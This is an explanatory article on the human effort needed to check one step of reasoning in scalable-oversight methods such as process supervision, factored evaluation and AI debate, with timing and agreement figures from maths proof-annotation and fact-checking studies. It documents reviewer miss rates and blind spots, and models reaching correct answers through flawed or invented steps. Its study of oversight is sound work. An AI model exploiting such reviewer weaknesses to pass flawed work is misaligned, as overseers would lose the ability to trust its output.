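# How much human effort it takes to check one step of reasoning, and how that cost scales

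## What does a person do when checking one step of reasoning?

Checking a step of reasoning means deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Teachers do this when they mark homework, referees do it when they read a scientific paper, and since about 2022 AI developers have recruited people to do it in bulk. A language model can write a long argument faster than anyone can read it, and the argument may draw on more knowledge than its reader has. Methods that aim to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided or affordably are called scalable oversight. Several of these methods cut an argument into small pieces, hand a person one piece at a time, and assume that the person can judge it. How much time and expertise the person needs depends heavily on whether the piece is about numbers or about the world.

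### Premises, conclusion and warrant

A reasoning step takes stated premises as given and draws a conclusion from them in a single move small enough to judge separately. The warrant is the reason the premises support the conclusion, and writers usually leave it unstated.

*Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from the research organisation Ought, gives a simple example. Beth bakes cookies over a week, 16 people share them equally, and the problem is to find how many each person eats. The second of the solution's four lines arrives at 96 cookies, and the third divides them among 16 people to get 6 each. The premises of the third line are the 96 cookies and the 16 equal sharers, and the warrant is that sharing equally means dividing. Anyone who can read the line already knows the warrant, so they only have to check one division. In the tutorial, a language model judges whether the step is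 correct, assuming that the previous steps are correct, and the same question would suit a person just as well. Because of that assumption, a reviewer (any person who checks a step) can check the division separately and should accept it even if the 96 is wrong.

The written reasoning in a solution to a school arithmetic problem can be wrong even when the calculations are right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model multiplied 3 by 2, then 6 by 2, and got the correct answer, 12. But it also wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". A person reading the sentences would catch these errors, which a check of the arithmetic alone would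 miss.

An archaeologist might reason that some stone tools lay in a layer of sediment, that the layer is two million years old, and that the tools are therefore two million years old. This step is no longer than the cookie step and involves no calculation. Ought (2022) gives this sort of inference as an example of a conclusion that people trust because they understand the process behind it: archaeologists estimate the age of the layer from iron-bearing minerals, which preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field at the time, and then date the tools by the layer. The warrant is that the tools went into the ground when the layer formed and have stayed there. This may be false at a particular site, since a burrowing animal can drop a tool into sediment far older than the tool. The step has real-world content, which means that its truth depends on facts and ordinary-language concepts as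 well as formal rules, so a reviewer can't learn whether the warrant holds just by reading the step.

### Why the single step matters

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's errors are so damaging in multi-step problems because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. This also makes small checks appealing, because if people can judge every step, they can judge the whole chain of reasoning, however long it is. Three oversight methods build on this idea.

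Step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, trains a model on verdicts about each step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final answer. In 2022, Ought argued for process supervision because the outcomes of some tasks, such as forecasts decades ahead, come too late to learn from. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two methods, on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then scaled process supervision up to harder problems, using about 800,000 step labels, each a reviewer's recorded verdict on one step.

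Human annotation is particularly costly for step-level labels like these, and high agreement between annotators is hard to reach, according to *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025). Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the choice among them as a trade-off between cost, scale and the fidelity of the labels. One common substitute is to have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes labels from Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks proofs, and uses them to train a verifier model, an AI model that judges whether steps are correct. The first method needs a known final answer and the second needs a formal statement. The stone-tool step has neither, so a person still has to judge it.

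Factored evaluation splits an argument into steps and gives each one to a reviewer who does not see the rest. Ought developed it as part of its work on factored cognition, the study of whether a group can do complex intellectual work when each member has only a little of the context. Ought (2020) tried it on short arguments about film reviews, hoping that untrained people could eventually spot-check experts in unfamiliar fields.

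In a debate, two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue opposite sides before a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's example with prime numbers shows how a small check can settle a much larger claim. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until one number is left. The judge only has to do some adding and subtracting and test that last number for primality. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty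 halvings.

In the theorem behind this example, the judge is an algorithm that never misreads the question or forgets a fact. Irving and colleagues treat whether people can fill the same role as an empirical question. Outside mathematics, debates also tend to end on statements that can't be checked by computation. In their other main example, two agents argue over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali, and the debate ends with the claim that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to know this already, look it up, or treat the other agent's silence as confirmation.

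Cutting work into small pieces does not make the pieces equally easy. Ought's sketch of a literature review on iron supplements includes two questions about each study: whether it is a randomised trial, and whether its risk of bias falls below an acceptable threshold. Both questions are short, but a reader can usually answer the first from the abstract, while the second takes a close reading of the methods and some training in what can go wrong with them.

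### Where the reviewer's time goes

It helps to break the time into parts:

**Time per step = number of reviewers × (reading + settling terms + learning concepts + looking for omissions + deciding and recording)**

This sum is useful for showing which parts of the work a given study measured, but it is not a published law. The parts overlap in practice, because a reviewer often discovers that a word is unclear only while looking for what is missing. A time from a maths experiment may consist almost entirely of reading and deciding, so applying it to archaeology assumes that the middle three parts take almost no time there too.

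The reviewer reads the step and whatever earlier text they need to follow it. This takes less effort per step when one person works through a solution in order, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did, because each line helps them understand the next. Those labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so they did not have to read the rest of the solution. A reviewer in factored evaluation has less to read but begins without the context that working through the earlier steps would provide.

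Settling terms means deciding what the words in the step refer to. "The age of the tools" could mean when someone made them or when they came to rest in the sediment, and the layer is evidence only for the second. A misreading like this can decide the verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper about whether people are good enough judges for debate, reports an informal trial in which experts debated before laypeople whether P and BPP are probably equal. P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly without random choices, and BPP is the class they can solve quickly with them. The layperson who was present for the whole debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. For the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, which is a sensible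 fix but adds time to every debate that uses it.

A reviewer who lacks the background for a step has to learn the concepts it relies on. To check the age of the sediment layer, a reviewer needs to know that the earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so a single magnetic reading fits many dates until another method narrows them down. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives medical malpractice as an example where the right answer may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Unlike the other parts of the effort, learning a concept once helps with later steps on the same subject, so the average effort per step depends on how many related steps the same person checks.

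An omission is evidence, a case or a condition that a step needs but does not mention. The cookie problem has none, because its author stipulated everything that matters. In the stone-tool step, possible omissions include the burrow, a flood that reworked the sediment, and a later pit dug through the layer, and the list has no obvious end. Feeling certain does not show that the search is complete. In the holiday debate described by Irving and colleagues, the judge may find Bali obviously right, having forgotten that a passport might not arrive in time. Once Alice raises the passport, the judge may be just as satisfied with Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service. Their procedure therefore stops when the other debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide. A reviewer working alone has no such signal.

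When a reviewer decides on a step and records the judgment, the form they fill in changes the question they are answering. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a correct reference solution and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues gave annotators the final answer but no reference solution, and offered three labels. They reserved "positive" for steps that were correct and also made progress, so a correct step that made no progress counted as neutral. Ought's reviewers gave a probability from 0% to 100%. A correct step that made no progress could therefore pass under Uesato's rule and get 95% from Ought's reviewers.

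The total effort also depends on how many people check each step, which is easy to overlook. Uesato and colleagues had a second person label 20% of their training solutions, or about 1.2 reviewers per solution, and all of the solutions used to evaluate their finished models. Ought had at least four people judge each step. When a study reports the time per judgement, that figure has to be multiplied by the number of reviewers to get the total time behind a usable verdict.

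### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can err by accepting a flawed step, which is a miss, or by rejecting a sound one, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of flawed steps the reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps the reviewer rejects.

A checking time means very little without both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Someone who approves every step at a glance needs about a second for each, never raises a false alarm, and misses every flaw. That person can still look competent on overall agreement, because about 73% of the labelled steps in the data of Lightman and colleagues count as correct, and blanket approval would match the labels roughly that often. To guard against this, the researchers marked in advance the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, then checked whether labellers caught them. Candidates also had to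 agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions before starting the main phase, which is a modest bar for competition-style maths problems with the final answers supplied.

The same hours of work can also produce very different error counts, depending on how researchers combine the raters' verdicts. Uesato and colleagues had two raters look for reasoning mistakes in solutions that had reached the right final answer. For one model, trained on final answers alone, 31.7% of the solutions contained an error if one rater's objection was enough, and 7.9% did if both had to object. Acting on a single objection catches more flaws but raises more false alarms than requiring two. The raters disagreed on nearly a quarter of the solutions, even though these were word problems for schoolchildren and the raters had a reference solution on the screen.

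To count either kind of error, someone must already know the right verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, but says this gets harder as the questions become more complex and value-laden. Maths problems come with an answer key, but for the stone tools the closest substitute is the opinion of archaeologists who know the site. Any mistakes in their opinion will affect a miss rate measured against it.

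## How long does it take to check a step in mathematics?

Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects in which to check reasoning. Terms such as "prime number" mean the same thing in every proof, mathematicians broadly agree on which inferences are allowed, and competition organisers publish official solutions. Reviewers still have to look for omissions, but they know where to look, such as in the conditions of a theorem or the cases of a proof. The time people need to check a mathematical step is therefore a rough minimum for steps of similar difficulty in subjects without these advantages.

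A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but most proofs, including those that language models usually write, are in ordinary mathematical prose. Two research groups had people check such proofs and published how long it took. Reviewers in one group spent about two and a half hours on each solution, and those in the other spent about six minutes.

### Two and a half hours a solution

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested whether verifier models could catch mistakes in proofs by the strongest AI systems of the time. The Salesforce team asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve 80 problems in explicit steps. The problems came from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a university contest. After removing unsuitable answers, such as those with only a few long, dense steps, the team had 200 solutions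 containing 1,860 steps, about nine per solution.

Turing, a company that supplies expert annotators, provided 52 people to label the steps. The paper's introduction overstates their qualifications by calling them PhD-level experts, since its appendix says that 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Before the main work, the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators and revised the instructions in response to their feedback. One annotator then labelled each solution, which went through three further rounds of review. The researchers also spot-checked batches as they arrived. Annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, the algebra program Mathematica and language models.

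On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and some took up to four hours. Across 200 solutions that comes to 510 hours, which fits the paper's total of "over 500 hours". The 63 minutes seem to cover all three rounds of review, because three 63-minute reviews per solution would have brought the total to 930 hours.

**510 hours ÷ 1,860 steps ≈ 16.5 minutes per step**

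The first annotation took about 9.7 of those minutes and the reviews 6.8, so each round of review took a little over two minutes per step. The total includes the time annotators spent understanding the problem and the official solution, which they had to do once per solution, however many steps it had. It excludes the pilot, the researchers' spot checks and the writing of the instructions.

The instructions help explain why a single step could take ten minutes. When a step cites a theorem, the annotator must confirm that all of the theorem's assumptions hold and that the step states and applies its conclusion correctly. If a solution says that a second case follows by a similar argument, the annotator must work out whether it does. Much of the time therefore goes to checking a step's justification, which the solution may not state. In one solution, the annotator noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro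 had made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left out a branch. An annotator who checked only the written algebra could have accepted both.

The average may understate the time needed for a step that a reviewer has to judge on its own merits. Under the project's rules, any step that relies on an earlier mistake is also incorrect, even if its own logic is sound. In the cookie problem, the division would be wrong whenever the 96 was wrong. Once annotators had found a mistake, they could reject later steps as soon as they saw that those steps depended on it. They labelled 780 steps incorrect, and the accuracy figures that the paper reports for verifier models imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error. If annotators had spent no time on incorrect steps after the first one in each solution, they would have spent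 the 510 hours on 1,238 steps, or about 25 minutes each. The true figure is probably between 16.5 and 25 minutes, because recognising that a step depends on a mistake takes some time, and a later step can contain a new mistake.

The paper reports statistics on the final labels but not how often a round of review overturned the previous verdict, so it is hard to know how many misses the additional 6.8 minutes per step prevented, or whether one round would have been nearly as good as three.

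### Six minutes a proof

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Peking University set out to train a model to judge whole proofs. As part of the project, four undergraduates labeled 864 AI-written proofs of competition problems. Two of them judged each proof, and a third settled any disagreement.

Judging the 864 proofs took about 90 hours, or 6.25 minutes per proof. Because at least two people judged each proof, each reading averaged at most about 3.1 minutes. If every proof had needed a third opinion, the average would have been about 2.1 minutes.

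The researchers then estimated how long it would take to label their whole training set of 20,904 examples by hand. They rounded their measured rate to 100 hours per thousand proofs but used 50 hours per thousand for the estimate, a rate they describe as conservative and optimistic but do not derive. That is three minutes per proof, about the time of one reading, so it would suit a project in which only one person judged each proof. Halving the rate also lowers the estimate for manual labelling, and so reduces the saving they claim. At 50 hours per thousand, the full set would take about 1,045 hours, but the paper's estimate is at least 1,200.

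To avoid that labour, the researchers audited their data in slices. A slice is a group of proofs that share a source of problems, a generating model and a prompting method, such as Putnam problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved from scratch. The procedure had several stages:

1. Three language models judged each proof a total of five times, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five verdicts agreed.
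2. For each slice, they generated a small pilot batch from 5% of the problems.
3. People checked samples from the pilot in three rounds, by the end of which they had covered about 2.5% of the slice. The models' verdicts had to match theirs at least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.
4. If a slice failed any round, the researchers discarded it. If it passed, they generated the rest of its proofs and used the models' unanimous verdicts as labels without further checks.

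Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with average agreement of 94.3%. In one failed slice, which contained rewritten proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the audit found a source of false alarms. All five model verdicts rejected 13 of the sampled proofs, but the human reviewers agreed with only 31% of those rejections.

This saves time because people judge whether a way of producing labels is reliable, so their effort depends more on the number of slices than on the number of proofs. According to the paper's table of audits, reviewers checked about 860 proofs across the 30 slices. At 6.25 minutes each, this would take about 90 hours, which agrees with the reported total of less than 100. The paper claims a twelvefold reduction, which is the estimated 1,200 hours divided by 100.

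That ratio rests on the questionable assumption that people would otherwise label all 20,904 training examples by hand. Only 15,076 of them are proofs that the language models labelled. Another 4,339 came from human sources, mostly official solutions that the researchers took as correct, and 1,489 were deliberately bad answers such as refusals. Hardly anyone would pay reviewers to check those last two groups one by one. Labelling only the 15,076 proofs by hand would take about 750 hours at the paper's lower rate and 1,570 hours at the measured rate, so the saving would be roughly eightfold or sixteenfold.

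The labels also differ from those people would have produced. Even in the slices that passed, the models and the reviewers disagreed on nearly 6% of the sampled proofs, and five of those slices had samples smaller than the researchers' minimum of 30 proofs. Requiring the models to be unanimous also removed the proofs they disagreed on, which may well be the ones people find difficult too. Part of the saving therefore probably came from leaving out hard proofs.

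### Why the two rates are so far apart

Checking a solution in the data of Pandit and colleagues took about 24 times as long as checking a proof in the data of Yang and colleagues. The additional rounds of review do not explain the difference, because without them one annotation of a solution took 90 minutes and one reading of a proof took about three, so the annotation took 30 times as long.

Some of the difference in time comes from what each group had to report. The Salesforce annotators judged about nine steps per solution and had to document every error, however minor. The undergraduates gave one verdict per proof, so they could stop at the first fatal flaw. But the Salesforce annotators spent three times as long on one step as the undergraduates spent reading an entire proof, so they must have been doing more than giving extra verdicts.

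One likely factor is how often reviewers saw the same problem. The undergraduates' set had 18 problems with 48 proofs each. If the four undergraduates shared the work evenly, each read at least 24 proofs of every problem, and by the tenth they would have known the main ideas and the usual mistakes. The Salesforce project had at most three solutions per problem, spread across 52 people, so annotators had to repeat most of the work of understanding a problem again and again.

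The two projects also used different problems and proofs. Nearly half of the Salesforce problems came from the Olympiad's shortlists, the pools of candidate problems for the contest, while the Peking University group removed problems that were too easy or too hard, along with truncated and obviously bad proofs. Because the projects differed in difficulty, reviewers, verdict and number of proofs per problem, their data cannot show how much each difference affected checking time. A proof with more steps also takes longer to check, even if each step is no harder.

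The undergraduates may also have missed more. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight undergraduates to judge four short student-written arguments for one theorem in number theory. Their initial verdicts were right 46% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. After they reread the arguments and discussed them with an interviewer, 81% of their verdicts were right. The sample was tiny and the students were new to proofs, while Yang and colleagues probably recruited stronger ones. But the study shows that the same person can reach very different verdicts after a quick reading and a careful one. Without an independent measure of how much Yang's undergraduates missed, the six-minute figure is the time taken to produce a label of unknown quality.

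### Stopping at the first error

Other large projects have saved time by asking reviewers only for the first wrong step. PRM800K, the dataset of step labels that OpenAI built for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. To make the labels more useful, OpenAI favoured solutions that its current verifier model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong.

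At 16.5 minutes per step, the dataset's 800,000 labels would take 220,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 110 people. At 30 seconds per step, they would take about 6,700 hours. OpenAI's labellers almost certainly worked much closer to 30 seconds per step, because they had easier problems, knew the final answer, and read the steps in order.

There is some evidence that the resulting labels are consistent. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 the correct answers and had it judge a random subset of the PRM800K steps. Its verdicts matched the human labels 95% of the time, compared with about 90% on 1,000 steps from general-knowledge questions, planning tasks and university-level proofs that the researchers had labelled by hand. But high overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement about the steps that are not correct. If 73% of the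 steps in the subset were correct, as in PRM800K as a whole, and all of the disagreements were about the rest, the model and the labellers would have disagreed on nearly a fifth of those remaining steps.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, used a stricter protocol at Shanghai AI Laboratory to collect about 40,000 annotated solutions to problems ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. A language model first condensed the reasoning in each solution to about seven steps by removing dead ends and repeated calculations. Three experts, working independently with a reference solution, then identified the first wrong step and briefly explained the error. Most errors came early, so a reviewer could often stop well before the end.

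The experts did not count a step as an error if it was "flawed but tolerable", meaning that a person could repair it in two or three sentences. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce told their annotators to record every error, however minor, so they could reject a slightly loose step that the Shanghai protocol would accept. A lenient rule can save time in arguments over small gaps, but the reviewer then has to estimate how long a repair would take.

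Wu and colleagues kept a solution only if all three experts thought it was correct, or if at least two of them found an error within two steps of each other. In their test set of about 2,200 solutions, all three experts agreed on 76.8% of the flawed school-level solutions, 85.4% of the flawed high-school competition solutions and 100% of the flawed undergraduate solutions. Two of the three agreed on the rest. These figures overstate how often experts agree, because the researchers had already discarded solutions with more serious disagreement. If only one expert noticed a subtle flaw, the researchers left the solution out, although all three experts had spent time reading it.

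The description of the protocol doesn't include annotation times. Having three people read each of 40,000 solutions requires 120,000 readings. At the two published rates, three minutes and 90 minutes per reading, that would take about 6,000 hours or 180,000 hours, which is a year's work for a few full-time staff or for about 90.

### What mathematicians do when they read a proof

Studies of professional mathematicians help explain how checkers spend this time. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 undergraduates while they judged short purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved their gaze back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the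 unstated justifications connecting one line to the next. Eye movements cannot show what a person is thinking, but this interpretation fits the Salesforce instructions, which required annotators to check those connections.

For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Weber watched eight mathematicians at work and interviewed them afterwards. Besides checking lines against formal rules, they sometimes built a small proof to justify a step, and sometimes tried examples until they felt convinced. Their approach also depended on the area of mathematics and on whether a student or a mathematician had written the argument. Trying an example is quick but riskier as a check on a general claim, so the time an expert spends on a step depends partly on how much they trust its author. It isn't obvious how much trust is appropriate when the author is an AI system.

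Experts also disagree about what a valid proof is. The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study disagreed even about some short arguments. In a larger study, *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. About 27% said it was and 73% said it wasn't, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

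The researchers tested whether the minority who accepted the argument had simply missed the flaw and needed more time. They showed them a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. These mathematicians seem to have had a different standard for how much justification a proof needs, and more time on the step would not have settled that. One argument cannot show how common such disputes are, and the researchers chose a borderline case. Still, some disagreement between reviewers will remain even in mathematics unless the instructions say how large a gap a proof may leave.

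The following table gives the published or calculated times for each kind of check.

| Study | Unit checked | Minutes per unit | Reviewer | Aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | One step, with three rounds of review | 16.5 | 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree | Official solution, internet, Python, Mathematica, language models |
| Pandit and colleagues | One step, first annotation only | 9.7 | Same annotators | Same aids |
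| Pandit and colleagues | Whole solution of about nine steps, with reviews | 153 | Same annotators | Same aids |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole proof, two or three readings | 6.25 | Four undergraduates | Not described |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole proof, one reading | 2.1 to 3.1 | Four undergraduates | Not described |
| Wu and colleagues | First wrong step in a condensed solution | Not reported | Three experts per solution | Reference solution |
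| Lightman and colleagues | Each step up to the first error | Not reported | Screened labellers | Final answer |

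## How long does it take to check a step that makes claims about the world?

A reviewer of the stone-tool step has to check whether the layer of sediment is two million years old, and whether the tools must then be the same age. Researchers have timed the first kind of check in biography, news and medicine, where people took from about ten seconds to 20 minutes per claim. Nobody appears to have published a time for the second kind on its own.

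### Checking a fact and checking an inference

A reviewer checks a fact by comparing the claim with a source, and checks an inference by judging only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, as with the division in the cookie problem. A step can pass either check and fail the other.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from the two numbers, so a reviewer checking the inference should accept it, but one checking facts should reject the Texas figure, which is far too high.

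Reasoning can also reach a correct answer through a false step. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a chain of medical reasoning invents a laboratory result and relies on it in later steps, but still correctly diagnoses an immature teratoma, a type of tumour. Checking only the diagnosis would miss the invented result.

Jacovi and colleagues made the two jobs separate tasks because they thought people find it easier to concentrate on one at a time. In the factual task, annotators compared a sentence with up to three short passages from Wikipedia. In the logical task, they read the whole chain, assumed its outside facts were true and judged whether each conclusion followed from the earlier steps. Five people did each task for every answer.

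Agreement was not high on either task, even when the two were separated. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no majority label among the five annotators. The annotators were not specialists and the questions covered general knowledge, so experts working in their own field might agree more often.

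### What it costs to check a fact

Fact checks are cheapest when they cover many simple claims about one subject. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split AI-written biographies into "atomic facts", statements that each contain one piece of information. Freelancers earning $15 to $25 an hour then checked the facts against English Wikipedia. Each biography cost $4 to annotate, and the biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model that wrote them. That works out to 10 to 15 cents and, at those wages, about 14 to 36 seconds per fact. Two freelancers labelled a tenth of the biographies, and their labels matched 88% to 96% of the time.

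These numbers are low partly because the researchers chose an easy subject. Biographies make specific claims that few people dispute, and a single Wikipedia page can settle dozens of them. Even so, when the researchers re-examined 30 facts that freelancers had marked as unsupported, they found that three were supported, typically by information outside the person's own page that a longer search could have found.

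Three freelancers with fact-checking experience worked even faster for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024). They took three to five minutes per paragraph of about 21 facts, or roughly 9 to 14 seconds per fact. Pairs of annotators agreed on 74% to 85% of the labels.

Checking takes longer when reviewers have to look beyond one encyclopedia. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports a pilot in which two annotators tried each of ten examples. The work was "extremely time-consuming" because people had to pick out relevant passages from search results by eye and could easily miss the best ones.

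In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) spared their annotators most of that searching. They collected AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan costs money. Software split the answers into claims and retrieved up to ten web pages for each one from a list of approved sites. Three professional annotators then read the pages in order, stopped when they could decide, and recorded the passage that decided it. They spent 294 hours on 5,856 annotations, or three minutes each. The contractor charged about $2.50 per annotation, so a claim with three annotators cost about $7.50 and took nine minutes of human time.

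That price excludes the pilot, in which annotators checked 219 answers, and the work of compiling the list of approved sites. The researchers also left out PDF files, because reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. A reviewer of the stone-tool step would probably need such a document, since archaeologists publish their evidence in long site reports. Even with the pages ready, 29% of the claims ended up labeled "not enough information".

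When one annotator found a passage that supported or refuted a claim and the other two found nothing decisive, Niwa and colleagues used the first annotator's label rather than the majority's. The three annotators therefore worked partly as separate searchers, which makes sense when the main danger is overlooking a passage. But one annotator who misreads a page can overrule two who read it correctly. To test the labels, two other people judged 50 claims from the passages the annotators had recorded, and both matched the original label on 94% of them. This shows that people agree about what a passage means once they have it, but not how often they would find the same passage.

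News readers take about as long. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 participants used a set of checking tools to investigate articles that relied on data. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including time spent reading the article and choosing claims.

Checking time varies widely between claims. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), the volunteers' checks fell into a fast group and a slow group. Volunteers could use common sense to quickly dismiss a story about a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, but other claims needed detailed investigation. They were poor at predicting which claims would be difficult. Professionals tended to verify each detail, whereas volunteers often relied on a general impression, so a shorter time may reflect a less thorough check. In *Scrutinizer* (2020), people checking statistical claims by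 hand took longer when a claim involved more values and operations.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two doctors judged whether systematic reviews supported individual facts from AI-written conclusions. A systematic review is a long paper that gathers and weighs the studies on one medical question. The doctors took longer still, about six minutes per fact, and agreed with each other on 69% of the facts. They agreed 83% of the time on the reverse task, deciding whether an AI-written conclusion covered a fact from the review. That task required less reading and had two possible labels instead of three.

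In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts earning $22 to $35 an hour took about 20 minutes to check each claim, so each check cost $7 to $12 per expert. In the final round, each expert judged the same five claims using ten research abstracts per claim. In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert decided that none of the abstracts was relevant. Agreement stayed low even though the researchers had revised the task several times in response to the experts' comments. Five claims are too few to show how often doctors disagree in general, but the study does show that experts given identical evidence can reach different verdicts.

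Reviewers can sometimes tell which claims are doubtful. For *VeriTrail* (2025), freelancers checked claims against nine or ten articles and noted when they felt unsure. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.68 on the 56% of claims that nobody felt unsure about and 0.38 on the rest. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others came from reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence.

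### Finding errors in long expert arguments

Checking isolated facts leaves out most of what a reviewer of an argument does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected longer arguments in which experts had identified the errors, for use in research on scalable oversight. The collection has five datasets:

- Modified TheoremQA contains 95 problems in mathematics, physics, engineering, computing and finance. A language model planted an error in each correct solution and named the step, and the researchers reviewed and corrected its work.
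- GPQA Diamond Plus contains 191 difficult science questions with misleading solutions. Experts, most of them with PhDs, revised the solutions and confirmed where the first error was.
- Adversarial MedQA contains 319 questions from medical exams, most of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians answered each question and wrote a critique of GPT-4's reasoning.
- Python650 contains 648 programming problems. Two programmers judged whether each program worked, then looked for flaws in an explanation defending it and another attacking it.
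- CELS contains 452 AI-written arguments about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. At least two experts marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading.

In the first two datasets, a model or an expert had inserted the errors, so the researchers knew where they were. The medical, programming and CELS reviewers had to find errors in text a model had written, which is closer to what oversight would require.

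The clinicians reported a median of 29 minutes per medical question. They could search the web but did not have the answer key, and the researchers had removed questions whose answers appeared on the first page of Google results. The two clinicians chose the same answer from five options on only 61% of the questions. Each matched the answer key between 51% and 59% of the time. Some mismatches were not errors, because many of the clinicians had trained in Britain and the questions came from American exams.

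At least one clinician's judgments also depended on beliefs about the model's accuracy. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had answered most of the questions incorrectly. The doctor who reviewed every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% afterwards. That doctor's agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' results did not change significantly.

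The CELS reviewers judged smaller units, and agreed on 84% of the Lojban sentences and about 80% of the sentences on surgery and law. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.66 for Lojban, 0.58 for surgery and about 0.52 for law.

These figures put a limit on how far anyone can trust one expert. If a sentence is either flawed or sound, then whenever two reviewers disagree about it, one of them must be wrong. They may also make the same mistake on sentences where they agree, so:

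**Average error rate of two reviewers ≥ share of sentences on which they disagree ÷ 2**

The reviewers disagreed about 20% of the sentences in the surgical arguments, so their average error rate there was at least 10%, unless some sentences had no single right verdict. That is possible for a label as loose as "misleading". The true rate is probably higher than 10%, because the researchers let one reviewer see the other's conclusions on five of the questions.

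A single objection was less reliable than a single approval. Both surgical reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479, so when one reviewer objected, the chance that the other did too was about 71%. When one reviewer accepted a sentence, the chance that the other did too was about 85%.

Recchia and colleagues dropped the disputed sentences and had further experts judge some of the rest. Three validators checked 168 surgical sentences on which the original pair had agreed, and their majority verdict differed from the pair's on about 9%. In law, one further expert judged each agreed sentence. Compared with the agreed labels, these experts missed 18% of the flawed sentences and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. A lone lawyer reviewing every sentence, including the disputed ones, would probably do worse.

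In programming, an objective test makes it much easier for checkers to agree. The two programmers agreed on whether a program worked 96.6% of the time, and they had to support each verdict with test cases. They agreed much less often about what was wrong with explanations that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. In most cases, only one programmer noticed any flaw, and their descriptions of the flaw matched for 26% of the explanations. A language model decided whether the descriptions matched, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap is very large.

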